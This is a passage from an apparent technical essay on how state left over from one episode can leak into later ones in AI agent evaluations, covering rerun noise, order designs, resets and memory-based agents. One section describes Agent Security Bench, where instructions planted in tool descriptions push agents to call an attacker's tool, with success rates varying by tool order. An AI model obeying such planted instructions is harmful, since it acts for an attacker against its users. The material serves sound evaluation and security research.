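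Paraphrased memory is especially difficult for methods that search for matching text. In *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) simulated 200 pairs of online discussions among agents that used a running summary as their memory. In each pair, the first agent to reply was hostile in one discussion and constructive in the other, while the later agents had the same neutral instructions in both.

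An automatic detector scored the summaries and the later agents' replies for toxicity from 0 to 1. Every summary, including those from hostile discussions, scored below the flagging threshold of 0.5. Yet the later agents' replies averaged 0.141 when the memory came from a hostile discussion and 0.001 when it came from a constructive one.

The memory caused only part of that difference, because the agents also saw the message they were answering. When Wang and colleagues removed that message and left only the memory, the difference was 0.097. The difference also varied greatly between models. In a separate test with Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, it was only 0.015 without any safeguards (standard error 0.008).

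Rewriting the summaries that the detector flagged didn't solve the problem. With the first model, GPT-4o mini, it left a difference of 0.086, while removing toxic messages before the software summarized them reduced the difference to 0.0004. Once the messages had been summarized, the detector could no longer detect what made the later replies hostile.

These experiments measured tone in simulated discussions, not success on evaluation tasks, so they don't show how much a paraphrased solution would raise an agent's score. But paraphrasing a solution could cause a similar loss of evidence. Suppose an agent fixes the login bug and its memory software saves the sentence "The fault was in how sessions expire, not in the password check." The note contains no line of the repair and no marker planted in the code, so a search for copied text would find nothing, but the next agent could still learn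 from the note where to look. A provenance label would still connect the note to the first trial if the harness attached the label when the software wrote the note.

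## Reordering and rerunning agent episodes

An evaluator can look for leaks between episodes by changing what runs before an episode and comparing success rates. This can reveal leaks that searching the logs can miss, such as a paraphrased note, because a note that helps the next agent raises its success rate. The evaluator doesn't need to know which file or note carried the leak. However, agents' results also vary when nothing has leaked.

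### How much identical runs differ

In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured how much results vary between reruns of SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of 500 tasks in which an agent fixes a reported bug in public software. They tested three models, each with two kinds of agent software and at two settings of temperature, which controls how much chance enters a model's choice of words. They ran each of the 12 combinations ten times, for a total of 60,000 episodes.

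The gap between the best and worst of ten identical runs was 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, and the standard deviation was 0.7 to 1.8 points. Results varied even at a temperature of zero, which should in theory make a model choose the same words every time. The servers that run these models round numbers slightly differently depending on the hardware and how they group requests.

Small differences between runs grow as an agent works. On one task, two runs at temperature zero were identical for the first 93 tokens. One agent then searched a single file, put its change in the wrong place and failed. The other searched the whole directory and succeeded. If the successful run had come second in a shared repository, an evaluator might have suspected that information had leaked from the first run.

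Repeated runs measure rerun noise only if they all start from the same state. If one run affects another, that effect becomes part of the measured variation, and the evaluator will later dismiss it as ordinary noise. It is therefore safest to measure rerun noise with runs verified to start fresh.

Machine settings can also change a score. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* tested one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six resource settings. The score was 6 points higher (p < 0.01) with no limits than under the strictest setting, which killed a container as soon as it exceeded the benchmark's recommended resources.

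In Anthropic's tests, raising resource limits to as much as three times the recommended level mostly prevented crashes and barely changed the score. Above that level, success rose by almost 4 points while crashes fell by 1.6, because agents could now install large packages and run heavy tests. An earlier episode that leaves a process running could have the same effect as a tighter limit by reducing the resources available to a later one, though Anthropic didn't test this. An evaluator looking for order effects has to keep resource limits the same in every group.

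Anthropic's engineers also noticed that pass rates vary with the time of day, probably because the model's servers are busier at some hours. They haven't measured the effect, but the variation is a good reason to run the groups mixed together over the same hours.

Total scores are a poor place to look for most leaks. Bjarnason and colleagues give a formula for the number of full benchmark runs each group needs. For a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, it is

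n = 2 × (2.8 × σ / Δ)²

where σ is the standard deviation between runs and Δ is the difference to detect. At their median σ of 1.5 points, detecting a 2-point difference takes nine runs per group. Now suppose a leak raises five of the 500 tasks from 50% to 90%. The total rises by only 0.4 points, and detecting that takes about 220 runs per group, or 110,000 episodes. An evaluator who already suspected those five tasks could test them directly with about 20 runs of each, or 100 episodes per group.

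### Four comparisons

| Design | What the evaluator compares | What has to be true | A leak it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen predecessor | Fresh runs of a task with runs after one particular episode | The groups differ only in what ran before | One from an episode the evaluator didn't choose |
| Random orders | Results for a task when another task ran earlier and when it ran later | The orders are random and every pass starts from the same state | State left before the first episode of every pass |
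| Trial number | First trials with later trials of the same tasks | Nothing else changes as the trials go on | One from other tasks that affects every trial equally |
| Number of workers | One episode at a time with many at once | Tasks, container limits and time of day stay the same | One through files that finished episodes left behind |

To test a suspected episode, the harness randomly assigns each run of the task to start either fresh or after that episode. Detecting a change in success rate from 50% to 70% takes about 93 runs in each group, with the same error rates as above.

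The earlier episode should be run afresh each time. An agent may leave a solution behind in one run and nothing in the next, so 93 copies of a single saved state would show only the effect of that state. A third group can start after an episode in which the agent did a trivial task. If the success rate also changes in that group, the cause is probably something that any episode does, such as filling a cache.

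**Random orders.** A shuffled pass through 100 tasks gives some information about every pair of tasks, because one task in each pair runs before the other. In 186 passes, or 18,600 episodes, every pair runs in each order about 93 times.

The evaluator can check the results with a permutation test. Suppose the evaluator plans ten passes and randomly picks five in which task A will run before task B. B succeeds in all five of those passes and fails in the other five. If the order had no effect on B, its ten results would have been the same whichever five passes the evaluator had picked. There are 252 ways to pick five passes from ten, and only two of them completely separate B's successes from its failures, so the p-value is 2/252, or about 0.008. The test is valid even if the agent's results vary a lot between passes for reasons unrelated to the order.

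This design is weak because B runs first, in a fresh environment, in only one pass in 100, so the comparison is usually between two used environments. Suppose ten tasks, including A, install the same package, which raises B's success rate from 50% to 70%. When A runs before B, B succeeds 70% of the time. When A runs after B, at least one of the other nine has usually installed the package already, so B still succeeds about 66% of the time, and the comparison shows a difference of less than 4 points instead of the full 20.

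Reordering also can't reveal answers built into a task or state that existed before the suite began. To detect that earlier state, the evaluator has to compare the results with runs from a verified clean copy.

**Trial number.** Evaluators who run each task several times may already have the data to compare success rates by trial number. In the earlier example of five trials in one repository, success rises from 50% on the first trial to 87.5% on the fifth, and about 23 such tasks would be enough to detect the rise. But if only ten tasks in a suite of 100 leak in this way, the suite's average success rate rises by less than 4 percentage points between the first and fifth trials. The standard error of that difference can be as large as 7 points, so evaluators would probably miss the leak.

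The evaluator can start different tasks on different days, so that each day includes both early and late trials. This helps keep a faster server from being mistaken for a leak between episodes.

When 16 workers share a machine, their episodes may compete for memory or overwrite each other's files. The model provider may also slow down requests from a customer who sends many at once. If the success rate falls with 16 workers, the evaluator can tell these causes apart by keeping all 16 but giving each its own machine. The load on the provider stays the same, so if the success rate recovers, the problem was on the shared machine.

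Some leaks occur only when two particular episodes overlap. If the harness runs 100 tasks in random batches of 16, any two tasks share a batch in about 15% of passes. If sharing a batch changes one task's score by 20 points, its average over all passes changes by only about 3 points. Recording which episodes overlapped lets the evaluator examine those passes separately.

### When changes cancel

Bounite and Iklassov changed the order of tools within an episode and measured how much an average can obscure. They did not change the order of episodes, but the same arithmetic applies.

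They used Agent Security Bench, in which an attacker plants an instruction in a tool's description to make an agent call that tool. Each of the 400 cases gets a verdict on whether the attack succeeded. The benchmark's code stores the tool names in a Python set, and Python lists them in an order that depends on a number called the hash seed. By default, Python picks a new seed each time the program starts, so the attacker's tool may come first in one run and last in the next.

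For seven open models, the researchers set up their servers so that repeating a run with the same seed gave the same 400 verdicts. Changing only the seed altered up to 17% of an agent's verdicts but moved the overall attack success rate by at most 5 points. With Gemma-3-27B, two seeds gave different verdicts on 7% of the cases but the same success rate, 8.2%. The verdict never changed in the 5,439 comparisons where two different seeds produced the same tool order, which is strong evidence that the seed affected verdicts through the tool order.

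Changes in individual verdicts don't always cancel out. In the benchmark, the attackers' tools have names that begin with a capital letter. Python sorts capitals before lowercase letters, so the attacker's tool came first in the sorted list and last in the reversed one. With Llama-3.1-8B, 193 attacks succeeded under the sorted order and 118 under the reversed order. Of the 93 verdicts that differed, 84 went from success to failure when the list was reversed.

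Episodes in a shared environment could produce either pattern. For example, a harness that always runs tasks alphabetically may give the same later tasks an advantage every time. The evaluator should compare results task by task as well as in total.

Few evaluators can make an agent's runs identical, and ordinary variation between runs can hide an effect. When Bounite and Iklassov used Gemini 3.8 Flash through Google's public service, 13.8% of the verdicts changed on identical reruns, and they couldn't separate the seed's influence from this variation.

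One seed sets the order for every case in a run, so the results of different cases can be correlated. Across the seven models, the variance of the attack success rate was 1.7 times what it would have been if the cases were independent. When the researchers gave each case its own random order, the ratio was 0.9. Similarly, if one episode fills a disk that 50 later episodes share, their 50 failures aren't independent evidence. To estimate the uncertainty of a total score, an evaluator should treat each whole pass as one observation.

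Testing two conditions on the same orders can make a small effect easier to see. One defence seemed to lower Llama-3.1-8B's attack success rate by 4.5 points with one seed and 1.8 with another. The researchers then drew eight new sets of tool orders and ran each set with and without the defence. The rate was lower with the defence in all eight sets, by an average of 4.8 points (p = 0.016 after correcting for a second test). An evaluator comparing two models in a shared environment can also give both the same task orders, starting each model from its own clean copy of the environment.

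### Separating order from noise

An evaluator who repeats a suite in a single order learns about rerun noise but nothing about the effect of order. With one run in each of many orders, the two are mixed together. Separating them takes several orders and several runs of each. The total variation in scores is then the sum of two parts:

total variance = average variance within an order + variance between the orders' true averages

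In an invented example, an evaluator runs a suite five times in each of ten orders, starting each run from a clean copy. Scores within an order have a variance of 2.25, and the ten averages have a variance of 2.45. Even if order had no effect, averages of five runs would have a variance of 2.25/5 = 0.45. Order therefore accounts for the remaining 2.0, about 47% of the total variance of 2.25 + 2.0 = 4.25. With only ten orders, this is a rough estimate.

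Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested every order of four tasks in *What Is the Influence of Task Order in Continual Learning?*, though not with agents. They trained models to predict where road vehicles would go at urban merges, highway merges, intersections and roundabouts. Each model learned the four tasks one after another, so carry-over was intended. The researchers ran each of the 24 orders three times with each of four training methods, for 288 runs.

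Task order accounted for 65% to 91% of the variation in the two main measures, which were the error on each task just after training and the later change in that error. Between 90% and 99% of the order effect came from which task was first. The urban merge task had 10 to 25 times less data than the others, and models that started with it learned it badly. Their average error after that first stage was 21.5 metres, compared with 1.0 to 2.8 metres for models that started with other tasks.

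When the researchers left the first stage out of the error measure, order accounted for only about a quarter of the variation, and differences between repeated runs accounted for about half. So the size of an order effect can depend heavily on one task, and an evaluator who can't try every order should at least vary which task goes first.

Two of the orders began with the same two tasks and differed only in the last two, yet the four training methods ranked in exactly the reverse order. Li and colleagues traced both rankings mainly to random differences in how well the models learned the first task, before the two orders had diverged. An evaluator who sees two models swap places after a change of order should therefore repeat both orders before attributing the swap to carry-over.

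### The cost of testing every pair

A suite of 100 tasks has 9,900 ordered pairs of different tasks. Testing every pair with 93 runs after each predecessor takes 920,700 runs. Each task also needs 93 fresh runs, which all its comparisons can share, for a total of 930,000 runs of the later task. If the harness saves the final state of every fresh run, those runs can also serve as the predecessors. Even then, at the 35-minute limit that Kassis used for bioinformatics tasks, the 930,000 runs could take 62 years if done one after another.

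At a 5% false-alarm rate, about 495 of the 9,900 pairs would look like leaks even if no episode affected another. The simplest correction divides the 5% by the number of comparisons. Each group then needs about 350 runs to detect the same change from 50% to 70%, which raises the total to about 3.5 million runs.

Logs of reads and writes can sharply reduce the number of runs needed. If they leave 50 suspicious pairs, the evaluator has to correct for only 50 comparisons. Each group then needs about 200 runs, or at most 20,000 in total. This reduction depends on the logs being complete.

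An evaluator who doesn't suspect a particular earlier episode can test many together. For a suite of 100 tasks, the harness makes 93 shuffled passes and saves the state at the end of each. It then runs every task once from each saved state and 93 times from a fresh state. This takes 27,900 episodes, including the passes. If a task's success rate differs between the saved and fresh states, the cause could be any of the 100 earlier episodes in a pass, including the one of the same task. An unchanged rate is only weak evidence that no earlier episode has an effect, because one episode may have removed what another left behind, or two may have had opposite effects.

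If a task's result changes when the episodes are reordered, the evaluator can search for the cause by repeatedly halving the list of earlier episodes that might be responsible, as programmers do with unit tests. Narrowing 100 episodes to one takes seven rounds. Running the task once after each half isn't enough to tell which half contains the responsible episode, because the agent's results vary randomly. Comparing runs after one half with fresh runs is also unreliable if each comparison has only an 80% chance of detecting the leak. If the responsible episode is in the tested half every time, the chance of getting all seven rounds right is 0.8⁷, or 21%.

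Comparing the halves with each other works much better. Suppose the later task succeeds 70% of the time after the half with the responsible episode and 50% after the other. With 93 runs after each half, the half with the larger change contains the responsible episode about 99.8% of the time, and all seven rounds identify the correct half about 98% of the time. This takes 1,302 runs of the later task, compared with 9,300 for testing the 100 suspects one by one.

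The saving disappears if the harness has to run all the earlier agents again, because that would add about 18,700 episodes. The harness can instead replay each agent's recorded writes. This works well for files and database rows but poorly for running processes and outside services.

These searches pick out the largest differences, some of which will be large partly by luck. The evaluator should therefore retest the final suspect with new runs.

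### Lessons from crossover trials

Medical researchers have a similar problem when they give one patient two treatments in turn. In the simplest crossover trial, half the patients receive treatment A and then B, and the rest receive B and then A. If A is a drug and B a placebo, the drug may still be working when the first group takes the placebo. The placebo then looks more effective than it is, as *Design, Analysis, and Reporting of Crossover Trials for Inclusion in a Meta-Analysis* explains.

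The same design can compare two models that have to share an environment. In the earlier example, two equally good models each gain 15 points from going second, so averaging over both orders correctly gives a difference of zero. But if only model A saves its work, model B gains 15 points from going second and model A gains nothing. Averaged over both orders, B then leads by 7.5 points only because A left work that B could use.

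Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments*, prove the general rule that averaging over both orders gives an error equal to half the difference between the two carry-over effects. Carry-over therefore causes no error as long as it is equal on average in both directions.

In 1989 the statistician Peter Freeman showed that testing for unequal carry-over before choosing how to analyze a crossover trial produces too many false positives, even when there is no carry-over. Grizzle proposed this procedure in 1965, and Koner (2024) describes it in *Statistical Methods for Crossover Trials*. If the test detects carry-over, the researcher uses only the first period, when no patient has had an earlier treatment. Otherwise the researcher uses both periods.

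This happens because the same chance difference can affect both steps. Suppose models A and B are equally good and neither affects later episodes, but the environments where A goes first happen to be easier. Scores there are higher in both periods, which may produce a false positive on the test for carry-over. The evaluator then discards the second period and relies on the first, in which A worked in the easier environments and looks better than B.

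The carry-over test also misses real effects. This is because it compares different groups of patients, while the treatment comparison uses differences within each patient. In the model Koner sets out, if patients differ from one another as much as one patient's measurements vary, the standard error for carry-over is about 3.5 times that for the treatment difference.

Liu and Zhang demonstrate the problem with a survey of about 450 people, who answered two wordings of the same question on a three-point scale. They subtracted 0.20 points from one group's second answers to imitate unequal carry-over. The test didn't detect this difference, although it shifted the estimated effect by 0.10, more than a third of the original 0.278.

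In a longer trial with the sequences ABAB and BABA, researchers can estimate carry-over from differences within patients, but *The performance of a two-stage analysis of ABAB/BABA crossover trials* (2011) finds that testing for it first still makes the final result unreliable. Senn reports in *Viewpoint* that researchers were still using the two-stage procedure more than 30 years after Freeman's paper.

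Liu and Zhang recommend using knowledge of the experiment to argue that carry-over should be about equal, then reporting how large a difference would overturn the result. For example, if one model leads by 6 points over both orders, a 12-point difference in carry-over could explain the whole lead. An evaluator who knows that only one model commits its work to a shared repository has little reason to assume the difference is small.

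Crossover designs also exist for more than two treatments. Williams (1949), in *Experimental Designs Balanced for the Estimation of Residual Effects of Treatments*, showed how to order the treatments so that each directly follows every other equally often. This takes n orders if the number of treatments, n, is even and 2n if it is odd. The four-test square shown earlier is an example. It also puts every test in every position once, which protects against a gradual change in the server.

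For 100 tasks, a Williams design needs 100 orders, or 10,000 episodes, yet each task directly follows every other task only once. Researchers usually pool results across pairs by assuming that a treatment has the same after-effect whichever treatment follows it. That may be roughly true of an episode that fills the disk, but it is a bad assumption for one that leaves behind a solution to a single task. If the solution raises that task's success rate by 20 percentage points and affects none of the other 98, the estimated after-effect is only about 0.2 points.

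Koner notes that crossover trials are unsuitable when a treatment permanently changes the patient, as a successful operation does. Many agent tasks have the same problem, because once one agent repairs a bug, another can't repair it again. But unlike a patient, the environment can often be copied, so each model can start from a fresh copy. The evaluator needs a crossover design only for services that can't be copied or restored.

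## Resetting and isolating the environment

Starting every episode from a fresh copy of the environment prevents most state leakage. To detect leakage, the evaluator can run the same episodes with and without a reset between them, keeping everything else the same. If the success rate changes by more than random variation between reruns can explain, something the reset removed was probably affecting the results.

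The reset can also change results directly. A restarted website may respond slowly until its caches fill again, for example. To allow for this, the evaluator can also reset an environment that no agent has used. In an invented example, four groups of runs have these success rates:

| | No reset | Reset |
|---|---|---|
| No earlier episode | 50% | 45% |
| After an earlier episode | 70% | 45% |

Without a reset, the earlier episode raises success by 20 points. With a reset, the earlier episode has no effect, but the reset itself lowers success by 5 points. An evaluator who compared only the two groups in the bottom row would estimate the leak at 25 points. Confirming that the reset removes a 20-point effect takes about 190 runs in each of the four groups, at the same error rates as before.

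If the success rate doesn't change, either nothing leaked between episodes or the reset didn't remove what leaked. The evaluator therefore has to know what the reset restores.

### What each kind of reset restores

Suppose an evaluator cleans up the online shop's repository after the login-bug episode with two standard git commands. Running `git reset --hard` with the starting commit returns every file git tracks to its original content. Then `git clean -fd` deletes untracked files and folders, and git reports that the project is clean.

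However, `git clean -fd` doesn't delete files that git is set to ignore, which in most projects include installed libraries and compiled code. If the shop's server runs a compiled copy of the login page, that copy may still contain the first agent's repair. The next agent then reads source code with the bug in it but can't reproduce the bug in the browser.

Adding the option `-x` deletes the ignored files too, but this can remove too much, because they may include a settings file the task needs. Neither version of the command deletes the first agent's commits, which a later agent can find through a leftover branch or git's log of recent changes.

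Other kinds of reset have their own gaps.

| Reset | What it restores | What can survive |
|---|---|---|
| Git cleanup | Tracked files, and optionally ignored ones | Old commits, running processes, everything outside the repository |
| New container | Files and processes inside the container | Shared folders, separate databases, caches on the host machine |
| Virtual-machine snapshot | The saved disk, and memory if the snapshot includes it | Changes on outside services and on disks the snapshot leaves out |
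| Database restore | Rows and tables | Uploaded files, search indexes, cached pages, queued writes |
| New accounts | Each agent's own settings, messages and login | Public posts, stock levels, usernames already taken |

Between episodes, the harness has to delete the Docker container and create another from the original image, because a restarted container keeps the files that the agent changed. Deleting the container can still leave its volumes, which are storage areas outside the container where websites often keep their databases. A new container attached to an old volume gets the old files.

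Restoring a virtual-machine snapshot that includes memory returns running programs to their saved state, but it doesn't reset services outside the machine. If the snapshot contains a login session that an outside website has since ended, every episode that starts from it will have a login that no longer works.

Manually deleting the rows an agent added restores less of the original state than reloading the whole database. Many databases number new rows automatically and don't reuse a number after a deletion. If the first agent placed order 1001 and the evaluator deleted it, the next agent's order will be number 1002. A grader that looks for order 1001 will fail a correct attempt, even though both agents started with identical rows.

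### Resetting one layer at a time

Comparing different kinds of resets can help an evaluator find a leak. VirtusLab's *Worker State Isolation* describes an experiment of this kind with Bazel, a program that builds software. Bazel can keep a helper process, called a worker, running between jobs to save startup time. One job can then affect the next through files or the worker's memory.

The engineers ran a job that left behind a distinctive value, then a second job that shouldn't have depended on it. When the value was in a file, the second job's output changed, and giving each job its own folder fixed the problem. Separate folders didn't help when the value was in the worker's memory, but running the second job in a new worker did.

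The test also compared process numbers to confirm that both jobs had used the same worker. Without that check, a clean result might only mean that Bazel had sent the second job to a different worker.

An evaluator can apply the same method to agents by restoring the repository, then the container, then the database, and measuring the success rate after each step. If the rate returns to its fresh-run value only after the database is restored, the leak probably runs through the database. But if a solution survives in both an old commit and a shared folder, removing only one may leave the success rate unchanged. The evaluator can check for such duplicates by starting from a clean environment and putting back one kind of leftover at a time.

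VirtusLab also warns against treating retries as a fix. A retry may run in a clean worker and pass, which makes an order-dependent failure look like an occasional random one. An agent harness that reruns failed episodes in new sandboxes could hide polluters in the same way.

Full isolation can be slow. When researchers gave each test in 20 Java projects its own process, the tests took 618% longer on average, so a ten-minute suite would take about 72 minutes. However, 70 tests that passed in isolation failed when run together.

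Bell and Kaiser (2014), in *Unit Test Virtualization with VMVM*, proposed resetting only what a test might have changed. Their tool, VMVM, runs all the tests in one process. It reruns a class's startup code only when an earlier test may have altered the class's shared variables and a new test first uses the class. This cut testing time by 62% on average compared with starting a new process for each test.

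VMVM restores variables in memory, but not files or databases. A harness could extend the idea to agents by logging writes and restoring only the parts of the environment that an episode changed. This would be riskier than restoring Java variables, because an agent can change its environment through many programs, and any change missing from the log would remain after the reset.

### How web benchmarks handled resets

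In web benchmarks, it can be hard to reset the environment without slowing the evaluation. Under WebArena's setup instructions, reproduced on Ecosyste.ms, evaluators host their own copies of the websites and restore them after completing all 812 tasks. VisualWebArena, a related benchmark of 910 tasks, adds instructions that include images, and some of its tasks also require resetting one particular website.

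Feng, Sharma and Maamari (2026) later followed the same schedule in *Environment Maps*, when they compared three ways of giving an agent information about WebArena's websites. They fully reset the containers before each evaluation run. If a run means one pass through the tasks, this keeps one version of the agent from inheriting another's changes, but an early task can still affect a later one in the same pass.

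In *The BrowserGym Ecosystem for Web Agent Research*, Le Sellier De Chezelles, Gasse and colleagues (2024) automated the reset between agents and tried to reduce conflicts between tasks. They also supplied the order in which AgentLab schedules dependent WebArena and VisualWebArena tasks.

The order limits how many tasks can run at once. AgentLab can run up to 20 tasks in parallel on a laptop and 50 to 100 on a large server, but only two to four for these two benchmarks. The order also doesn't protect later tasks from every mistake. For example, an agent that should edit its own profile might delete a post that a later task needs.

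AgentLab also relaunches tasks up to three times after system failures. This helps when a server stops responding, but if the failed attempt had already submitted a form, the next attempt may start on the altered website.

Other benchmarks avoid these problems by design. Each task in MiniWoB, an older set of simple browser tasks, runs on its own web page with no shared server. Le Sellier De Chezelles and colleagues report that WorkArena, a benchmark of office tasks, also prevents parallel attempts from interfering with each other, although it uses a full business platform.

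In 2025, *Let's Think in Two Steps* reported that, in data other researchers had collected with BrowserGym, the software sometimes didn't renew cookies and session data between episodes, which left agents in unexpected states. The paper tested whether AI models could judge if an agent had succeeded, and these broken episodes made some failures unusually easy to recognise. Stale sessions could therefore make the agent seem worse and the judge seem better than they were.

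The researchers rebuilt the VisualWebArena software so that each environment could reset properly and several could run side by side. They measured how long the full benchmark took:

| Setup | Total time | Average per task |
|---|---|---|
| Original software, no resets | 2 days 20 hours | 4 min 31 s |
| Original software, with resets | 3 days 18 hours | 5 min 58 s |
| Rebuilt software, with resets, five environments | 12 hours 13 minutes | 50 s |

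In the original software, resets added about 22 hours, or a third of the running time. The rebuilt version was more than seven times as fast as the original with resets. Running five environments in parallel can give at most a fivefold speedup, so other improvements probably account for the rest.

One agent's success rate rose from 41% to 47% after the rebuild, but the increase can't be attributed to resets alone because the researchers also corrected graders, made drop-down menus clickable and changed how the software waits for pages to load. Measuring the effect of resets would require running the rebuilt software with and without them.

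Resets have since become faster and require less storage. ServiceNow's *Environments* provides versions of four WebArena websites that reset faster and total about 76 GB, down from about 399 GB. *WEBSERV* presents a system that launches and resets isolated web servers for training agents, and reports starting them about five times faster and using about 240 times less storage.

### Leaving out tasks that change the website

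Another way to avoid conflicts is to remove the tasks that cause them. Che, Yan and colleagues (2026) did this in *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* so that they could run many VisualWebArena attempts in parallel. They excluded tasks such as placing an order or publishing a post, because these change the shared websites and can affect other attempts. This left 201 read-only tasks from the part of the benchmark they hadn't used for training.

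Each of the two models attempted each task 64 times, for a total of 12,864 attempts per model. If every attempt needed a reset that took as long as in the original VisualWebArena software, resets alone would take about 13 days per model in a single environment. Excluding the tasks that needed a reset avoided this delay but changed what the evaluation measured.

An agent can do well on the remaining tasks without completing a purchase or publishing a post. Its score is therefore weak evidence of whether it would buy the right item, submit a form twice or edit someone else's listing. These are among the most important behaviors to test before giving an agent access to a real account.

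The mix of websites changed too. Classified advertisements make up 26% of the full benchmark, but 96 of the 201 tasks, or 48%, based on the percentages Che and colleagues report. The shop's share fell from 51% to 34%. Some of this change may come from how the researchers divided tasks between training and testing.

A smaller set of tasks also makes comparisons less precise. With 64 attempts per task, training increased the number of tasks the model solved at least once from 70 to 80, with a 95% interval of 1 to 19 for the gain.

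An agent may change a website even when its task only requires reading it. For example, an agent looking for the price of a blanket might add it to the cart, and if every attempt uses the same account, the next agent will find it there. An evaluator can reduce this risk by blocking requests that change the website, or by logging them and resetting the site whenever one occurs.

It may be better to keep both kinds of task and isolate them differently. WebArena Verified, the revised benchmark that Feng and colleagues used, labels each task as retrieving information, navigating to a page or changing something. A harness could run the retrieval and navigation tasks on shared websites and give each task that changes something its own copy of the site.

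### Checking that a reset worked

A reset command can finish without an error and still leave something behind. An evaluator can check for this by hashing the files before any agent has run, then comparing those hashes with new ones taken at the start of each episode. For a database, the evaluator can export the tables in a fixed order and hash the export. The export should include the counters that number new rows, or the check will miss problems like the order number in the earlier example.

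Some differences are harmless, such as the times recorded in log files or a new container's network address. The evaluator has to exclude these without excluding the whole folder that contains them, since an agent could have left something else there. File hashes can't show whether an old server is still running, so the check should also list running processes and open network ports.

Planted markers, described earlier, can show which part of a reset needs repair.

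An evaluator can also test the reset with a reference solution, a script known to complete the task:

1. Run the script in a fresh environment and confirm that it passes.
2. Reset the environment and run the script again. A failure suggests that the first run left something harmful, such as a username that is already taken.
3. Reset the environment once more and grade it without doing anything. A pass suggests that the earlier solution survived.

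The last step is necessary because the second run of the script could pass even if the reset did nothing. If the script repairs a bug that an earlier run already repaired, the grader will still find working code.

Before using that step, the evaluator should confirm that an agent that does nothing fails the task in a fresh environment. Otherwise, the evaluator could mistake a grader error for an effect of leftover state. *Let's Think in Two Steps* found that VisualWebArena's original graders sometimes gave full marks to an agent that had done nothing, because no item on the website matched the request.

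Grading an untouched environment also can't reveal every leftover that could help the next agent. For example, an old commit containing the solution doesn't repair the current files, so the grader will correctly report a failure, but the next agent could still find the commit. The evaluator therefore also needs hashes or markers to detect such leftovers.

AgentLab has a tool that repeats the actions from an earlier episode and shows how the text sent to the model differs between the two runs. Le Sellier De Chezelles and colleagues designed it to detect changes in live websites, but an evaluator could also use it to check a website after a reset. Differences in the first few steps are the most informative, because a small early change can alter everything after it.

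A reset that fails only occasionally can pass many checks, so it is safer for the harness to run a quick check before every episode and stop if the starting state is wrong.

The harness should also record which kind of isolation it used. VirtusLab found that a Bazel build could succeed after Bazel switched to a different execution method from the one being tested. An agent harness might likewise reuse an old sandbox when it can't create a new one, and the final score wouldn't show this.

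### Does a fresh environment make detection unnecessary?

Some evaluators may reasonably prefer to give every episode a fresh environment instead of looking for leaks between episodes. If each episode starts from the intended state and nothing else can affect it, earlier episodes can't change its chance of success, and the order of episodes doesn't matter.

Resetting the environment also takes much less time than testing every pair of tasks for interference. With the original software, resets added 22 hours to a pass through VisualWebArena. Testing every ordered pair of its 910 tasks, with 93 runs per pair, would take about 77 million episodes. The rebuilt software completed the benchmark with resets in less than a fifth of the time that the original needed without them, which weakens the objection that resets are too slow.

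However, supposedly fresh environments can still contain leftovers, as Kassis's reused containers did. New containers can also affect each other while they run, as the contrast between mini-SWE-agent and Harbor showed.

Despite these gaps, isolated environments are still better than shared ones, but the isolation needs testing. When every episode starts with a fresh copy of the environment, the evaluator can usually check for effects between episodes with hashes, markers and a few comparisons between isolated and parallel runs, instead of searching through all earlier tasks. Outside services still need closer monitoring because the harness can't restore them.

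A different objection is that a fresh environment is unrealistic. An agent at work may find old branches, half-finished repairs and badly entered customer records. If it has only worked in clean environments, its score may overestimate how well it will cope with these.

The concern is sensible, but leftovers from earlier benchmark tasks are a poor substitute for the ones an agent would meet at work. The benchmark leftovers depend on the order of the tasks and on what the earlier agents happened to do, so a second evaluator who runs the tasks in a different order will test the agent in a different environment. Some of the leftovers may be solutions to the same task, which an agent at work would rarely find.

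An evaluator can keep episodes isolated and still include realistic leftovers, such as old files and processes, by saving an untidy environment and restoring it before every episode. *SWE-Residual* does this with states that other agents left behind. The leftovers are then part of the task and the same for every agent. The evaluator can also give agents a tidy version of the task to measure how much the leftovers affect their success.

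Resetting the environment after every task can't show how an agent copes with problems that build up from its own work. An agent might leave a small error in a customer database each day and fail only after a month. To study this, the evaluator has to let the environment carry over from one task to the next and reset it only between sequences of tasks. Each sequence then counts as one observation, so 20 sequences of 30 tasks provide 20 independent results, not 600.

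## Memory that is meant to carry over between tasks

Developers build some agents to learn from earlier tasks. For these agents, order dependence is part of what an evaluation measures, so an evaluator can't treat every effect of an earlier episode as a fault. But leakage can still occur. An agent that is allowed to consult its own notes might also find an old git branch, and either could raise its score, so the evaluator has to find out how the earlier episode affected the result.

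### How an agent learns from earlier tasks

Many of these systems leave the model unchanged and add software around it. The software records an episode, including what the agent saw and did. A model then reads the record and writes a lesson or a reusable skill, which the software saves. When a later task begins, the software searches for relevant saved entries and adds them to the agent's input.

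In an invented example, an agent takes eight steps to find a customer's latest order on a shopping site. The saved lesson is "Open My Account, then My Orders; the newest order is at the top." A later task asks what the customer last paid for a lamp. The software retrieves the lesson, and the agent finds the order in three steps.

Three well-known systems save different things. AWM (Agent Workflow Memory) writes workflows in ordinary language from successful episodes. ASI (Agent Skill Induction) writes short Python programs that the agent can run as a single action. ReasoningBank saves reasoning strategies drawn from both failures and successes.

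Saved skills can break even on a website that hasn't changed. ASI's programs often identify buttons and links by numbers that the browser software assigns dynamically. If a program's first click reloads the page, the next number it uses may belong to a different button or to nothing. An agent that reads the page before every action avoids this problem.

### Comparison with an agent that has no memory

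In June 2026, *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* compared these three systems with a stateless agent, which starts every task with no memory of earlier ones. The comparison used 655 WebArena tasks on four websites, with three runs for each combination of agent and model. The table shows average success rates.

| Model | Stateless | AWM | ASI | ReasoningBank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
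| Gemini 3 Flash | 44.78% | 39.34% | 41.02% | 39.33% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 32.67% | 27.02% | 29.00% | 24.58% |
| Qwen 3.6-27B | 42.14% | 38.01% | 40.15% | 37.00% |

The stateless agent had the highest average with every model, but it could take 15 steps per task and the others only 10. It also read each page with duplicated text removed. The researchers allowed the extra steps because writing and retrieving memories uses tokens that an agent could otherwise use for the task. With Gemini, the stateless agent still used fewer tokens per task, about 74,000 compared with 83,000 to 107,000 for the agents with memory. With GPT-5.4-mini, AWM and ReasoningBank used slightly fewer tokens than the stateless agent.

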